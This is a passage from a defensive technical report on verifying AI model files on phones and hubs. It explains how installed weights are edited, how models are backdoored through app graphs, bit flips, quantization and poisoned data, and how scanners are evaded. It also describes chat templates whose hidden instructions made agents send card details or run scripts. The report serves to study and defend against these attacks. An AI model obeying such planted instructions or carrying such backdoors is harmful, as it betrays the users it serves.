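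Each entry holds the hash of an app file, the kind of hash, the app's package name and its version number. The log is itself a hash tree, but each step combines two hashes instead of 128. The first version of the app log had 1,797,152 entries when Google archived it in 2026. To prove that an entry is in the log, Google needs to supply about 21 hashes, or 672 bytes, because 2²¹ is just over 2 million. The user combines these hashes with the entry's own hash and compares the result with the log's root hash, which Google signs.

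Anyone who has kept an earlier root can also check that the new tree contains everything in the old one, so Google cannot quietly delete or rewrite an entry that others have seen.

Google could still, in principle, show one version of the log to most people and another to a chosen target. Outside witnesses prevent this by recording the roots they see and comparing them. *Binaries Under Doormats*, written by davek on behalf of the team at Google, describes the log as "independently witnessed", but Google's developer documentation says the company plans to connect the log to a public network of witnesses and meanwhile encourages outsiders to monitor it.

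The log also works only if somebody compares the apps on a phone with it. Google has published tools for doing this, and it presents the log as a way to detect and deter unauthorized releases. An app that isn't in the log could still be installed and run until a user or researcher checks it.

#### Downloaded weights

The two logs cover files in Android's app and module formats. If Google puts the weights inside one of these files, the hash covers them too. The logs have no entries for weights that a phone downloads separately, as it does with Gemini Nano. They also don't cover models in other companies' apps, whether or not the models come with the app.

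According to Google's *Private Compute Services*, the app that downloads files for AICore has a Protected Download function that can check a file against a transparency log to confirm that it is an official Google resource. The app also offers an ordinary web download, and Google gives updated machine-learning models as an example of its use. Gemini Nano could arrive by either route, so it is unclear whether any public log lists its weights.

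One purpose of the log is to rule out secret updates. *Binaries Under Doormats* gives the example of a court that secretly orders a company to send one user a version with a backdoor. If the app's code is in the log but its weights are not, the company could change the app's behaviour through the weights instead. The logged code offers some indirect protection if it checks the weights against a signed hash, because outsiders can examine how it does so. But a company under such an order could sign the altered weights as well.

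### Checking at start-up and checking at use

Apple protects its system software with one hash tree for the entire system volume, as its *Signed system volume security* explains. Apple signs the root of the tree, called the seal, which covers every byte of the volume. Macs have had this protection since macOS 11, and iPhones and iPads since iOS 15 and iPadOS 15.

After an update, the device computes the seal from its own files and compares it with the value Apple signed. It checks the seal again each time it starts. On a Mac with an Apple chip, it does so before the kernel starts. If the check fails, the Mac stops and asks the user to reinstall macOS. Mac owners can turn the protection off, but iPhone owners cannot.

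People may go weeks without restarting a phone, so a check made only at start-up would leave a long gap between checks. Apple therefore also hashes data on the system volume, including ordinary data as well as program code, each time the device reads it, and withholds any that does not match. Apple's separate code-signing check applies when the system prepares program code to run, so it does not cover weights, which are data.

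The sealed volume covers only the system content that Apple has signed. The larger Apple Intelligence models and the models in apps arrive separately, so they need their own check. The next section describes an experiment that altered models Apple had already installed.

The timing of the check matters more when the model is stored outside a sealed volume. If the browser verifies version 5 after downloading it on Monday and malware changes the file on Wednesday, the browser will load the altered file on Thursday unless it checks again. CoSAI recommends verifying a model after the download and again just before loading it into memory.

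If a program hashes the weights file, closes it and reopens it to load the weights, an attacker can swap the file in between. The program can avoid this by reading the file into memory once, hashing that copy and loading the weights from it. For a memory-mapped file, fs-verity gives equivalent protection by checking each block as it is read from storage. Neither method protects against malware that later changes the weights in memory or alters the checking program.

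### What each check proves

A faulty or backdoored model passes all these checks if the publisher signed it, so CoSAI suggests that publishers also sign statements about a model, such as its score on a test. The signature shows who made the statement and whether it has since been changed, but the publisher could still have run the test badly or made up the result. The table applies only if the checking software is intact.

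| Check | What a pass proves | If the signing key is stolen | If the publisher signed a faulty or poisoned model | If the model changes after the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash compared with a trusted copy | The file is the one the trusted hash came from | No key is involved, but an attacker may replace the trusted hash | It passes | Unnoticed until the next check |
| OpenSSF signature with a long-lived key | The key's holder approved this set of files | The thief's model passes | It passes | Unnoticed until the next check |
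| OpenSSF signature with Sigstore | A particular account signed this set of files | There is no lasting key to steal, but an attacker who takes over the account can sign, and the log records it | It passes, and the log shows which account signed | Unnoticed until the next check |
| Hash tree with a signed root | Each block read so far matches the signed file | The thief's model passes | It passes | Later reads from storage fail, but changes in memory go unnoticed |
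| The Update Framework | The files belong together and were current when the publisher last signed a timestamp | One key is not enough to add a model, if the publisher has divided the keys properly | It passes until the publisher replaces it, and the device then refuses to go back | Unnoticed until the next check |
| Transparency log | The publisher publicly listed this file as a release | The thief's file is missing from the log, or visible in it | It passes, and the listing is public | Unnoticed until someone compares the file with the log again |
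| Sealed system volume | The system files are the ones Apple signed | The thief could seal an altered system | It passes | Later reads from storage fail, but changes in memory go unnoticed |

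## Altering a model already installed

The checks described so far protect a model only if a program on the device runs them. If none does, an attacker who can write to the installed files may need to change only a few of the model's parameters, rather than replace the whole model.

### Why a few bytes can reverse an answer

Suppose, to keep the arithmetic short, that the last layer of the scam filter receives only two numbers for each message. The first is high when the message presses the reader to pay, and the second is high when it resembles the user's ordinary notifications. The layer has four weights, two for each class. It multiplies the two numbers by each pair of weights, adds up the results, and gets one score for "scam" and one for "harmless". It then turns the scores into a probability:

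probability of scam = exp(scam score) ÷ (exp(scam score) + exp(harmless score))

For the message about the parcel, the two numbers are 3 and 1.

| Version of the layer | "Scam" weights | "Harmless" weights | Scam score | Harmless score | Probability of scam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.0 and −0.8 | −0.6 and 1.4 | 2.2 | −0.4 | 0.93 |
| One sign changed | −1.0 and −0.8 | −0.6 and 1.4 | −3.8 | −0.4 | 0.03 |
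| All four weights overwritten | −20 and −20 | 20 and 20 | −80 | 80 | 0.00 |

A 32-bit number stores its sign in a single bit, so changing one bit moves this message's score from well above the 0.8 threshold to far below it. Overwriting all four weights changes 16 bytes. If the two inputs are never negative, as in many networks, the filter then classifies nearly every message as harmless. A message whose inputs are both zero produces an exact tie.

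Most weights matter much less than these. In a large network, a typical weight is one of thousands that contribute to a sum, and later layers may smooth out an error. The last layer is sensitive because no later layer can smooth out its errors.

The damage can escape notice because the model still runs. The file stays the same size, and the runtime opens it, performs the same operations and returns a valid probability. Antivirus software that looks for malicious code finds none, because the attacker changed only data.

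### The edits to Apple's models

In November 2026, Agyemang and colleagues reported making such edits to models that Apple ships. The 1,137 files they studied came from two devices and from six system images covering iPhones, iPads, Macs and Apple TV. For most of the study they only read the files or ran copies of the models on a computer. They made the edits on one of the two devices, a virtual iPhone running iOS 26.1. They had jailbroken it, meaning they had bypassed Apple's restrictions and gained full control of the system.

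The researchers changed weight files in the folders where iOS keeps them, loaded the models from there, and compared the predictions with those of the originals. Afterwards they restored every file and confirmed with SHA-256 that it matched the original.

One of the models helps iOS decide whether to group a set of events or show the most recent one. The researchers overwrote four of its weights, or 16 bytes. Its predictions for seven of the eight test inputs then switched from "group" to "most recent", with a probability of 1.0, and its prediction for the eighth became a 50/50 tie. In a model that predicts whether the user will engage with a widget, reversing the signs in 64 bytes of the final layer changed every test prediction from "not engaged" to "engaged".

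The researchers found no checksum or signature check on the weights in the code they inspected. The only protection they observed was the sealed system volume. On the jailbroken device they could make that volume writable until the next restart, and the altered files then loaded normally.

The 16-byte edit replaced about 8 percent of the first model's weight file, which is only 208 bytes long. The result shows that an attacker can easily overturn a tiny model's outputs, but not that 16 bytes would do the same to a 4 GB language model. The researchers also tested only eight inputs.

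The researchers needed considerable access to alter the models. On an ordinary iPhone, even an attacker with administrator rights could read the models but not rewrite the sealed ones. Restarting the virtual phone restored the seal and the original predictions, but the researchers argue that an attacker who controls the start-up process could make the changes last. They regard the missing check as a property of Apple's platform, although they made all their edits on a virtual phone.

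They also did not show an effect on a live feature. They loaded the same files that iOS uses and saw the predictions change, but did not observe a system process acting on an altered prediction. Nor is there a response from Apple on this point, because the researchers did not file the finding. They reasoned that exploiting it requires full control of the device. (They did file three other reports from the study, and Apple declined all three because none of the problems crossed a security boundary.)

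All the edits were to files on the sealed volume, so the experiment leaves open what happens to the models that Apple delivers separately.

Some models are also meant to change after installation. Eleven of the collected files, copies of three different models, have a setting that lets the device retrain them for its user. The two models that the researchers altered are both among these three. A fixed hash can't protect a model that the device may legitimately rewrite, because personalization and tampering both change the weights. The device would have to sign each new version itself, or keep the personal part in a separate file.

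### Earlier attacks on models inside apps

Research on altering installed models began with Android apps. *DeepPayload* (Li, Hua and colleagues, 2021) added backdoors to already compiled models by changing the graph and leaving the weights alone. A small added network checks the camera image for a trigger. If it finds one, a switch replaces the model's answer with one the attacker has chosen.

The researchers asked 30 people to photograph a trigger, such as an alert icon on a phone screen, in ordinary surroundings. The extra network correctly classified 93.5 percent of the photos for the icon, but only 78.5 percent for a handwritten letter. Adding it to five well-known image models slowed each one by less than 2 milliseconds per image and lowered its accuracy by at most 1.4 percentage points.

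The researchers then tried the method on 116 apps from Google Play that contained a model. Of these, 54 still worked normally with the altered model. The 54 included payment apps and a traffic sign reader, which mistook a stop sign with a sticker on it for a no-stopping sign. The researchers submitted the altered apps to VirusTotal, a service that runs files through many antivirus programs, and none of the programs reported a problem.

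In the 54 successful attacks, the researchers unpacked the app, changed its model and repacked it, so the attack would affect other people only if they installed the altered copy. Another 34 apps detected the repackaging and refused to run. Most of the other failures came from formats that the researchers' tool did not support.

Later work made the changes to the model harder to detect. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack to Real-world Models in Android Apps* (2025) describes converting an app's model back into a trainable form, then training the backdoor into its weights, so that the graph gains no suspicious branch. Its triggers are imperceptible changes to an image. The attack benefits because apps only pass data to the model and read its output, without monitoring the steps between.

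TYPHON, published earlier in 2026, needs no training. According to Huang and colleagues, whose lead author also worked on TYPHON, it builds a writable copy of an installed model and calculates which values to put in selected weights. The altered model either performs worse or contains a backdoor while still doing well on ordinary inputs. The hard part is finding the few weights that matter among a very large number.

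Publishers can also use the same technique. *THEMIS*, a tool from 2025, changes some of a finished model's weights to add a watermark, a hidden pattern that helps the owner recognize stolen copies. Huang and colleagues report that it worked on 327 of 403 Android apps. Mobile runtimes treat models as read-only, but this evidently does little to stop anyone who has the file from altering it.

### Flipping bits in memory

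An attacker can also alter the copy of the model in memory without changing the stored file. Memory chips store each bit as a small electric charge, in rows packed closely together. Reading some rows very often can disturb the charge in a neighbouring row until a bit changes from 0 to 1 or back, an effect called Rowhammer. The attacker needs a program running on the machine but does not need physical access to it.

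*BitHydra* (2025), which describes an attack that makes a language model's answers require more computation, explains why a file check misses changes made in memory. The operating system keeps recently read files in memory. If an attacker flips bits in that copy, a program that opens the model later receives the altered weights, while the file on disk still matches its hash. Restarting the machine clears the altered copy.

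Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, produced the first such flips in the memory of a separate graphics card, an NVIDIA A6000 for workstations. They found eight bits they could flip and tried four of them on five image-recognition models with 16-bit weights. Two of the flips cut average accuracy from 71 percent to about 0.1 percent, roughly what random guessing would give.

Two of the four bit flips changed the highest bit of a weight's exponent, the part of the number that sets its size. In the 16-bit format, turning this bit on multiplies a weight smaller than 1 by 65,536, so 0.01 becomes about 655. The other two flips changed less important digits and shifted accuracy by less than 0.1 points. For each flip and model, the researchers tried 50 different weights and reported the worst result.

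The attack required the attacker's program to share the card with the victim's, as can happen in a data centre, and the card's error correction to be off. The researchers found no bit flips on an RTX 3080 laptop card or an A100 server card.

A single flip would also do less damage to most models on phones, because quantized weights have no exponent. In the 4-bit example from the section on packaging, one flipped bit changes a weight by at most eight steps, or about 1.45. The scale is a more attractive target, because every weight in the group depends on it.

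| Study | Target | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Accuracy of image models | A6000 card shared with the victim, error correction off |
| *GPUBreach* (2026) | Control of the card's memory, and from there the whole system | A6000 card, error correction off |
| *TFL* (2026) | Chosen outputs of a language model, with at most 50 flips | A test machine whose memory the researchers had mapped beforehand, finding about 5.5 million bits they could flip |
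| *Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?* (2025) | A language model stored as one GGUF file, with a single flip | Remote access to the victim's machine |

Newer attacks may not require error correction to be switched off. *GPUThor* (2026) notes that four earlier attacks on graphics cards produced only tens of bit flips in each memory bank, and presents a method aimed at cards with error correction switched on.

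The experiments on NVIDIA cards do not apply directly to phones, which use a different kind of memory, but Lin and colleagues cite earlier attacks that used Rowhammer to gain control of phones. They also cite measurements showing that about 4,800 rapid reads could flip a bit in one generation of phone memory, compared with 139,000 in older computer memory.

### Why attack the model at all?

Someone with full control of a phone can read the owner's messages, record passwords or replace the banking app, so altering the weights of a scam filter seems a roundabout way to do harm. *GPUBreach* supports this view by showing that the memory bit flips that ruin a model can also give an attacker control of the system.

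The objection seems right in most cases for a single person's device, but it is weaker when many people or programs use the same file. For example, one edit to the shared copy in Chrome or Android's AICore could affect every website or app that uses it. Agyemang and colleagues point out that an altered file prepared for one Apple platform would work on every other platform that uses the same bytes. The attacker would still need a way to get it onto those devices.

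An altered model can also do harm that is hard to trace. An attacker could edit a filter so that it misses one kind of scam, then remove the malware used to make the edit. Nothing suspicious would be running, and the filter would keep failing until an update replaced the file. How long the effect lasts depends on where the model is stored, and on Apple's sealed volume a restart ended it.

An attacker does not always need full control of the phone. Li and colleagues note that some apps keep their models in shared storage, where another app could find and replace them. They did not count these apps. Android has since restricted access to shared storage, so this attack probably works in fewer cases than it did in 2021.

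Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Practical Deployment-Stage Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks*, argue that attacks on installed models deserve more attention than attacks during training, because they can happen on the devices of ordinary users, who have little expertise. This argument doesn't show how often such attacks happen.

Huang and colleagues conclude in their survey that many attacks on mobile models depend on strong assumptions. A backdoor, for example, usually does harm only if the victim installs the altered model and the attacker then presents the trigger. With a face-recognition app, the attacker has to stand in front of the victim's phone to do this. Presenting the trigger to a scam filter is easy, since the attacker writes the message.

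### The owner as editor

The device's owner has the access that other attackers struggle to get. *TZ-LLM* (2025), a paper on protecting language models on phones, treats the owner as a possible attacker because people can jailbreak their own phones. If the model comes from a public hub, the owner doesn't need to jailbreak the phone, because the file is an ordinary download.

Many owners have harmless reasons to edit a model, such as adapting it to their language or profession. But the same access lets them remove its refusals. Companies train language models to decline some requests, such as those for help with building weapons. This training changes the model's weights, so anyone who can edit the weights can weaken its effect. Very small changes may be enough. *Invisible Hands* (2025) cites a 2024 study, PrisonBreak, in which flipping fewer than 25 bits made language models answer requests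 they normally refuse.

A publisher therefore can't promise that every copy of a model will keep refusing. It can report how the file with a particular hash behaved in its tests and promise to deliver that file through its own channel. A rule that must bind a device's owner has to operate somewhere the owner doesn't control, as in Chrome's 2025 scam detection, where Google gave the final verdict on its servers.

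Device makers can also have the hardware report what it is running. *AttestLLM* (2025) describes a system that hides a watermark in the model's weights. An isolated part of the processor checks for the watermark, and a hypervisor, a program that runs beneath the operating system, ensures that the model in use is the one that passed. This protects a maker's reputation from altered models on its own devices, but has no effect on an owner who copies the file to another computer.

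### Defences and their costs

The table gives the measured overheads of the main defences. The figures come from Huang and colleagues' survey, except those for error correction, which Lin and colleagues measured on the A6000.

| Defence | Effect on tampering | Cost | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash check when the app loads the model (MMGuard) | The app refuses an altered model | Loading takes 50 to 69 percent longer, or 449 ms on average | The checking code itself, and the model in memory |
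| Error-correcting memory | The hardware repairs single flipped bits | 3 to 10 percent slower, with 6.5 percent of memory lost | Several flips close together, and files on disk |
| Obfuscation (ModelObfuscator) | The attacker has more trouble finding the weights that matter | About 1 percent slower, with about 20 percent more memory | Any edit the attacker still manages to make |
| Whole model in isolated hardware (TZ-LLM) | The operating system can't reach the weights during use | First token 5.2 to 28.3 percent later, and generation 1.3 to 4.9 percent slower | Models that were already altered, unless the system checks them first |
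| Part of the model in isolated hardware (TensorShield) | The operating system can't reach the selected weights | 23 to 85 minutes of measurement in advance for each kind of hardware | The rest of the model |

Of these options, a check at load adds the least overhead for small models. Agyemang and colleagues say that a hash for each file would have caught every edit they made. The separate weight files in their collection total about 800 MB, so a device that hashes 2 GB a second could hash them all in 0.4 seconds, and any one model in far less. The check has to be in a part of the system that the attacker can't change. MMGuard puts it in the app, so someone who repackages the app can try to remove it.

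Encryption mainly hides the weights, though it also reveals changes if the publisher adds an integrity check. The device still has to decrypt the model before running it. *TZ-LLM* cites research showing that most apps leave their models unprotected, and that some of those that encrypt the file still let attackers copy the weights from memory. Obfuscation has a similar weakness because the disguised model must still produce the original answers, and someone who watches it run can work out what the disguise hides.

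Isolated hardware offers the strongest protection while a model is running. On phones with Arm processors, a feature called TrustZone can set aside memory that the main operating system cannot read or write. *FlexServe* (2026), which uses this kind of isolation for language models, is designed to keep working when an attacker has taken over the kernel, the core of the operating system. However, *THEMIS* notes that few current mobile systems use isolated hardware for models and that supporting models from outside developers is complicated. Huang and colleagues add that each design has to work with many model formats, runtimes and chips.

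Protecting only part of the model saves time and isolated memory, but designers choose that part mainly to prevent theft. The weights most useful to a thief are not necessarily the ones that would do the most damage if changed.

Research across the field emphasises defences against theft. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* found that half of the defences in the papers it reviewed address theft, although theft accounts for about a quarter of the attacks. Huang and colleagues list 26 defences in their overview and credit only MMGuard with countering backdoors and edited weights.

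## Receiving the wrong model through the normal channel

An attacker who cannot reach the files on a device may still get its owner to install the wrong model. The download succeeds, the runtime loads the package, and the model may answer well. But the model's name may have led to someone else's file, the file may contain more than a model, the model may behave differently once quantized, or the publisher may have unknowingly released a bad model.

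Most phone owners mainly face the last of these, because Apple, Google or an app's developer chooses their models. The others affect people who download models from public hubs, including app developers, who can pass a bad model on to everyone who installs their app.

### Look-alike uploads

In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, an open model that finds and removes personal information in text. Within weeks, someone uploaded a repository called "privacy-filter" to Hugging Face under the account name Open-OSS, with a description nearly identical to OpenAI's. The uploader told users to run a script that would supposedly start the model. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026), the script downloaded a program that stole data from Windows computers.

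The copy reached first place on Hugging Face's list of trending models, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in 18 hours (The Hacker News, *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face*, 2026). Somebody had probably inflated both numbers to make the repository look trustworthy, so they are weak evidence of how many people ran the script. Investigators found six more repositories with a similar script, most of them named after well-known models.

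### Abandoned account names

A user can avoid a look-alike by reading the name carefully, but even the correct name can lead to the wrong model. A model's name on Hugging Face consists of an account name and a model name. Suppose a messaging app downloads a third-party scam filter called "safetext/scam-filter" (an invented name). If SafeText later deletes its account, anybody can register "safetext" again and upload a different model as "scam-filter".

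*Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025) describes two versions of this problem. If SafeText closes its account, the app's downloads fail, and the developer has a chance to notice before a stranger takes the name. The problem is harder to spot if another company buys SafeText and moves the filter to its own account. Hugging Face then redirects requests from the old name to the new one, so the app keeps working even after SafeText's account is gone. When a stranger registers the old name and uploads a model there, the redirect stops and the app receives the stranger's model.

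The two researchers, from the security company Palo Alto Networks, tested this on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, cloud services whose catalogues include models from Hugging Face. In each catalogue they found models whose original account no longer existed. For each service, they registered one of the available account names and uploaded a model containing code that would connect back to them. Deploying the model through the catalogue gave them access to the machine that ran it. On Google's service this was a container with limited reach, and on Microsoft's they had the machine's permissions.

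Google now searches its catalogue every day for models whose owners have disappeared and blocks their deployment. Saraf and Balassiano also found thousands of open-source projects that refer to names a stranger could register. They report no case of a criminal doing so. They ran their tests on servers, but an app that downloads a model by name has the same weakness. Even if the app accepts only a format that cannot run code, the stranger could replace the filter with one that lets scams through.

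### Why a revision hash helps

Saraf and Balassiano recommend that developers request a model by its exact revision as well as its name. Each model on Hugging Face is a repository in Git, a system for tracking versions of files. Git identifies every saved revision by a hash computed from the files and their history. A stranger who takes over the name cannot make different files that produce the old identifier.

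| What the app asks for | While SafeText's account exists | After SafeText deletes it | After a stranger registers the name |
|---|---|---|---|
| The name only | SafeText's latest version | An error, or the buyer's copy if the model has moved | The stranger's model |
| The name and a full revision hash | The version the developer tested | An error, or the tested version if the model has moved | An error, or the tested version if the stranger has copied it |

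If an app pins a model's revision, a takeover can break the download but cannot change what the app receives. The developer has to pin the revision's hash, because the owner of a repository can point a branch or version label to something else. The app also relies on the hub to send the right files for that revision, so it is safer to include the SHA-256 hash of the weights in the app and check the download against it. Developers can avoid depending on the hub by keeping their own copy of the model.

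Pinning ensures only that an app always downloads the version its developer chose, even if that version was already malicious. The app also receives no corrections until the developer tests a newer revision and changes the hash.

### Files that run code, and the scanners that look for them

The most direct attack through a model file uses pickle, the Python format whose files are small programs. heise online's *Hugging Face* describes a case in which the security company ReversingLabs found models on the Hugging Face hub that opened a connection through which an attacker could send commands to the user's computer.

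Hugging Face runs several scanners on uploaded files and shows users the most severe verdict, according to *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025). Some scanners read the file without running it and compare the functions it calls with a list of forbidden or permitted ones. Others load the file in an isolated environment and watch what it does.

In *ShadowPickle* (July 2026), Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun measured how well five freely available tools tell malicious pickle files from harmless ones. They used three methods to hide malicious code in 3,000 models, then compared the tools' results on these with their results on 3,000 popular models that Hugging Face considered safe.

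| Tool | Method | Malicious models flagged, out of 3,000 | Harmless models flagged, out of 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickleScan | List of forbidden functions | 0 | 0 |
| ModelScan | List of forbidden functions | 0 | 0 |
| Fickling | List of permitted functions, with further analysis | 3,000 | 2,834 |
| PyTorch's restricted loader | List of permitted functions | 2,039 | 54 |
| ModelTracer | Loads the model and watches it | 2,681 | 0 |

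Fickling caught every malicious model, but it also flagged 94 percent of the harmless ones, so its warnings carried almost no information. ModelTracer did best, but it has to run the suspicious file, which requires more computing power and a safe environment.

PyTorch's loader caught all 2,000 files made with two of the methods but only 39 of the 1,000 made with the third. The third method used a function on the loader's permitted list, but required the victim to have installed a package that replaced that function with a malicious version. The loader checked the function's name but didn't check whether the function had been changed.

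The researchers also uploaded examples to Hugging Face. The site's version of PickleScan flagged two of the three methods, and its other four scanners flagged none.

The researchers designed these files to avoid detection, so the figures show what a skilled attacker can get past the scanners, not how many real malicious uploads the scanners miss. All three methods needed the victim to install a library or an extra file, which is an obstacle, but model pages often ask users to do this.

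Earlier tests had also found large gaps in model scanners. *The Art of Hide and Seek* (2025) collected 133 functions that could run code and tried them against four scanners, two of them services on Hugging Face. Most of the scanners missed all or nearly all of the functions. Kellas and colleagues got a malicious file past ModelScan by writing to disk through a less common Python library that was not on ModelScan's list. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* found that one Hugging Face scanner relied on file extensions, so it flagged a malicious pickle under some names and skipped the same file under others.

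Scanners may also ignore a format entirely. *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (2024) found that Hugging Face's scanner had flagged 5,137 of 13,466 files in formats that can run code. Most of the others used non-pickle formats that the scanner did not cover. The files were not necessarily malicious, but a developer who accepts only formats without executable code avoids most of this uncertainty.

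### Faults in the programs that open model files

A file in a safe format can still exploit a bug in the program that reads it. The packaging section described such bugs in llama.cpp, ONNX and ExecuTorch, and the developers have fixed all of them.

The chat template in a GGUF file has also allowed attacks. Some versions of llama-cpp-python, a library for using llama.cpp from Python, ran the template without limiting what it could do, so a malicious template could run Python code on the user's computer when the library loaded the model. The developers fixed the fault, CVE-2024-34359, in version 0.2.72. JFrog, a software security company, knew of no other case in which loading a GGUF file led to this kind of attack, and says the fault does not affect Ollama.

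The fix stops a template from running arbitrary code, but a template must still be able to add text to the conversation. Fogel and colleagues point out that a fully updated runtime will therefore run a template that adds harmful instructions.

### Hidden instructions in the chat template

Besides the accuracy tests described in the section on packaging, Fogel and colleagues tested doctored templates on agents, programs in which a model takes actions such as clicking buttons or editing files. An agent can do more damage than a chatbot that gives a wrong answer.

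In one test, a browser agent with a doctored model bought two items from a mock shop. When the payment form appeared, the hidden instruction made the agent send the buyer's name, address and card details to the researchers' server before completing the purchase normally. This happened in all four trials. In three other trials, where the task never reached a payment form, the agent sent the server nothing. A coding agent likewise added a malicious script to a web page in all five trials that included the trigger phrase.

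Results varied more in larger tests. On AgentDojo, a standard set of agent tasks, the attack succeeded in 61 and 69 percent of triggered runs with two models but only 19 percent with a third. The third model often reached its token limit while reasoning, or focused on the user's task, before it acted on the hidden instruction. On a second set of tasks, one defence lowered the attack's success rate against one model from 83 to 36 percent, but the agent then completed none of its legitimate tasks.

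#### The November 2026 campaign

Attackers were using doctored templates by late November 2026. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face, which found five malicious ones with 2,428 downloads in total.

Two of the five contained a Windows trojan, a program that gives an attacker control of the computer. It was at the end of the GGUF file, after the weights, in a part that runtimes do not read. The template included an instruction for the model to begin every reply with a command that would extract and start the trojan. *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026), a Russian news report, explains that chatting with the model did not infect anyone unless they ran the command. If they did, the trojan could steal saved passwords, record keystrokes and take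 pictures with the webcam.

The other three repositories targeted coding agents. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that their templates contained instructions for any agent with command-line access to download and run a script whenever the user typed "What is". Düzgün could not establish what the script did.

The download count overstates the number of victims because the attacker added the malicious template to the two trojan models only on 26 November. Earlier downloads contained the trojan but nothing to start it. Pinning an earlier revision would have kept users from receiving the new template, which anyone fetching the model by name after that date would have received.

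Five is also a minimum, because a scan finds only the signs its author thought to look for. Even so, such rarity makes false alarms a problem for scanners. PyTorch's loader refused 54 of 3,000 harmless models in the test above, or 1.8 percent. A scanner with that false alarm rate would flag about 59,000 harmless repositories out of 3.27 million to find the five.

#### Who should check the template?

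In June 2025, Pillar Security, where Fogel works, told Hugging Face and LM Studio, a program for running models locally, about doctored templates (Pillar Security, 2025). The company says neither classed them as a vulnerability in its platform, which left users to check the files. It also said an attacker could make the hub display a clean template while the downloaded file contains a different one. Pillar Security sells AI security products, but the 2026 campaign supports its warning.

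Checking templates automatically looks feasible. According to Fogel and colleagues, all the GGUF files on Hugging Face in April 2026 contained only 3,130 distinct templates. A hub or runtime could compare each file's template with those the original publishers released and warn the user if it matched none of them. This would also flag some harmless templates, since volunteers often correct mistakes in the originals, but people could review a few thousand by hand.

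### Models that misbehave only when quantized

A template is readable text, so an expert who reads it can find a hidden instruction. An attacker can also hide bad behaviour in the weights so that it appears only after somebody quantizes the model.

The attack works because many different weights round to the same stored number. In the 4-bit example from the section on packaging, the scale was 0.181, so every weight between about 0.82 and 1.00 rounds to 5. The table shows the four weights from that example and a slightly different second set. The sums are for a layer whose four inputs are all 1.

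| | Weights | Stored at 4 bits | Sum at full precision | Sum after quantization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.82, −0.31, 0.05, −1.27 | 5, −2, 0, −7 | −0.71 | −0.73 |
| Second model | 0.98, −0.28, 0.08, −1.27 | 5, −2, 0, −7 | −0.49 | −0.73 |

Suppose a model misbehaves when the sum is below −0.6. At full precision, only the first model misbehaves. After quantization the two are identical, and both misbehave.

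An attacker can train a model to misbehave, then retrain it to behave well while keeping each weight within the range that rounds to the same number as before when quantized. The attacker publishes the retrained model at full precision, where it passes its tests. An honest volunteer then quantizes it for home use and unknowingly restores the bad behaviour.

#### The experiments on GGUF

Earlier attacks of this kind worked only on simple rounding methods, for which an attacker can calculate the exact range within which each weight can change without altering its stored number. The common GGUF methods adjust the scale to each small group of weights, so the ranges depend on one another. In *Mind the Gap*, Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) instead estimated ranges that usually preserve the stored numbers. In one check, about 80 percent of the numbers stayed the same, which was enough for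 the attack to work.

The tests covered three models with between 1.5 and 8 billion weights and nine GGUF formats that use from 2 to 6 bits per weight. Depending on the scenario, the quantized model wrote insecure code, refused harmless requests, or mentioned McDonald's in its answers. The table gives the results for the largest model, Llama 3.1 8B, and a common 4-bit format.

| Measure | Original model, full precision | Altered model, full precision | Altered model, 4 bits |
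|---|---|---|---|
| Code without detected security flaws | 71.5% | 99.9% | 20.0% |
| Harmless requests refused | 0.7% | 1.4% | 24.2% |
| Answers mentioning McDonald's | 0.1% | 0.6% | 86.9% |

At full precision, the altered model wrote safer code than the original, which would make it attractive to download. It scored 65.7 percent on a general knowledge test, compared with 65.9 percent for the original. The quantized version scored 64.6 percent, so an ordinary quality test would not have raised suspicion about either version.

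One altered model could misbehave in all nine formats, mentioning McDonald's in 24 to 86 percent of its answers depending on the format. The researchers also weakened safety training in smaller models. An altered version of Llama 3.2 with 1 billion weights gave in to 4.3 percent of attempts to get around its safety training at full precision and 92 percent at 4 bits. The original model gave in to 20 percent at full precision.

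Whether the attack works depends partly on the quantization method. The insecure-code model was made for GGUF, but under two other methods only 13 and 43 percent of its code was free of detected flaws. The McDonald's model had a success rate of little more than 1 percent under those methods.

#### Defences against it

Egashira and colleagues restored the original level of code security by adding a small amount of random noise to the weights before quantizing them, so that some round to different numbers. They had to find the right amount for each model by trial and error. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 worked best for a Qwen model with 3 billion weights, but Llama 3.1 8B needed only 0.0001, and its quality was already falling noticeably at 0.001.

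Testing the quantized file would also expose behaviour this frequent, if the tester looks for the right thing. If 87 percent of answers mention McDonald's, a handful of questions is enough to reveal it. Insecure code is harder to spot because it can still do what the user asked.

A signature does not protect against this attack. The original publisher could sign the full-precision weights and the volunteer could sign the quantized file, and both signatures would be accurate, because the volunteer converted exactly the model that the attacker released.

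### A faulty release from the right publisher

A model can also be bad even when everything about its delivery, from the account name to the signature, is genuine. This happens when somebody has corrupted the publisher's training data or the computers that build the package.

Suppose the company behind the scam filter collects training messages from many outside sources, and one supplier has labelled every message containing a particular phrase as harmless. The filter learns to associate the phrase with harmless messages. It catches ordinary scams as well as before, so the company releases it. Egashira and colleagues cite demonstrations of such data poisoning at every stage of training a language model, from the initial training on large amounts of text to the later stages that teach it to follow instructions and decline harmful requests.

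An attacker could instead interfere after training. Egashira and colleagues also mention research in which a compromised compiler adds the backdoor. The publisher then signs a backdoored package built from a clean checkpoint.

A publisher can detect interference with the build by having two computers convert the same checkpoint and comparing the hashes of the results. This works only if the conversion software always produces identical bytes from the same input and the attacker has not compromised both machines. The comparison cannot reveal poisoned training data, because both computers would start from the same poisoned weights. Repeating the training is rarely practical, and because training involves randomness, two untampered runs would normally produce different weights.

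### Checking a model without trusting its label

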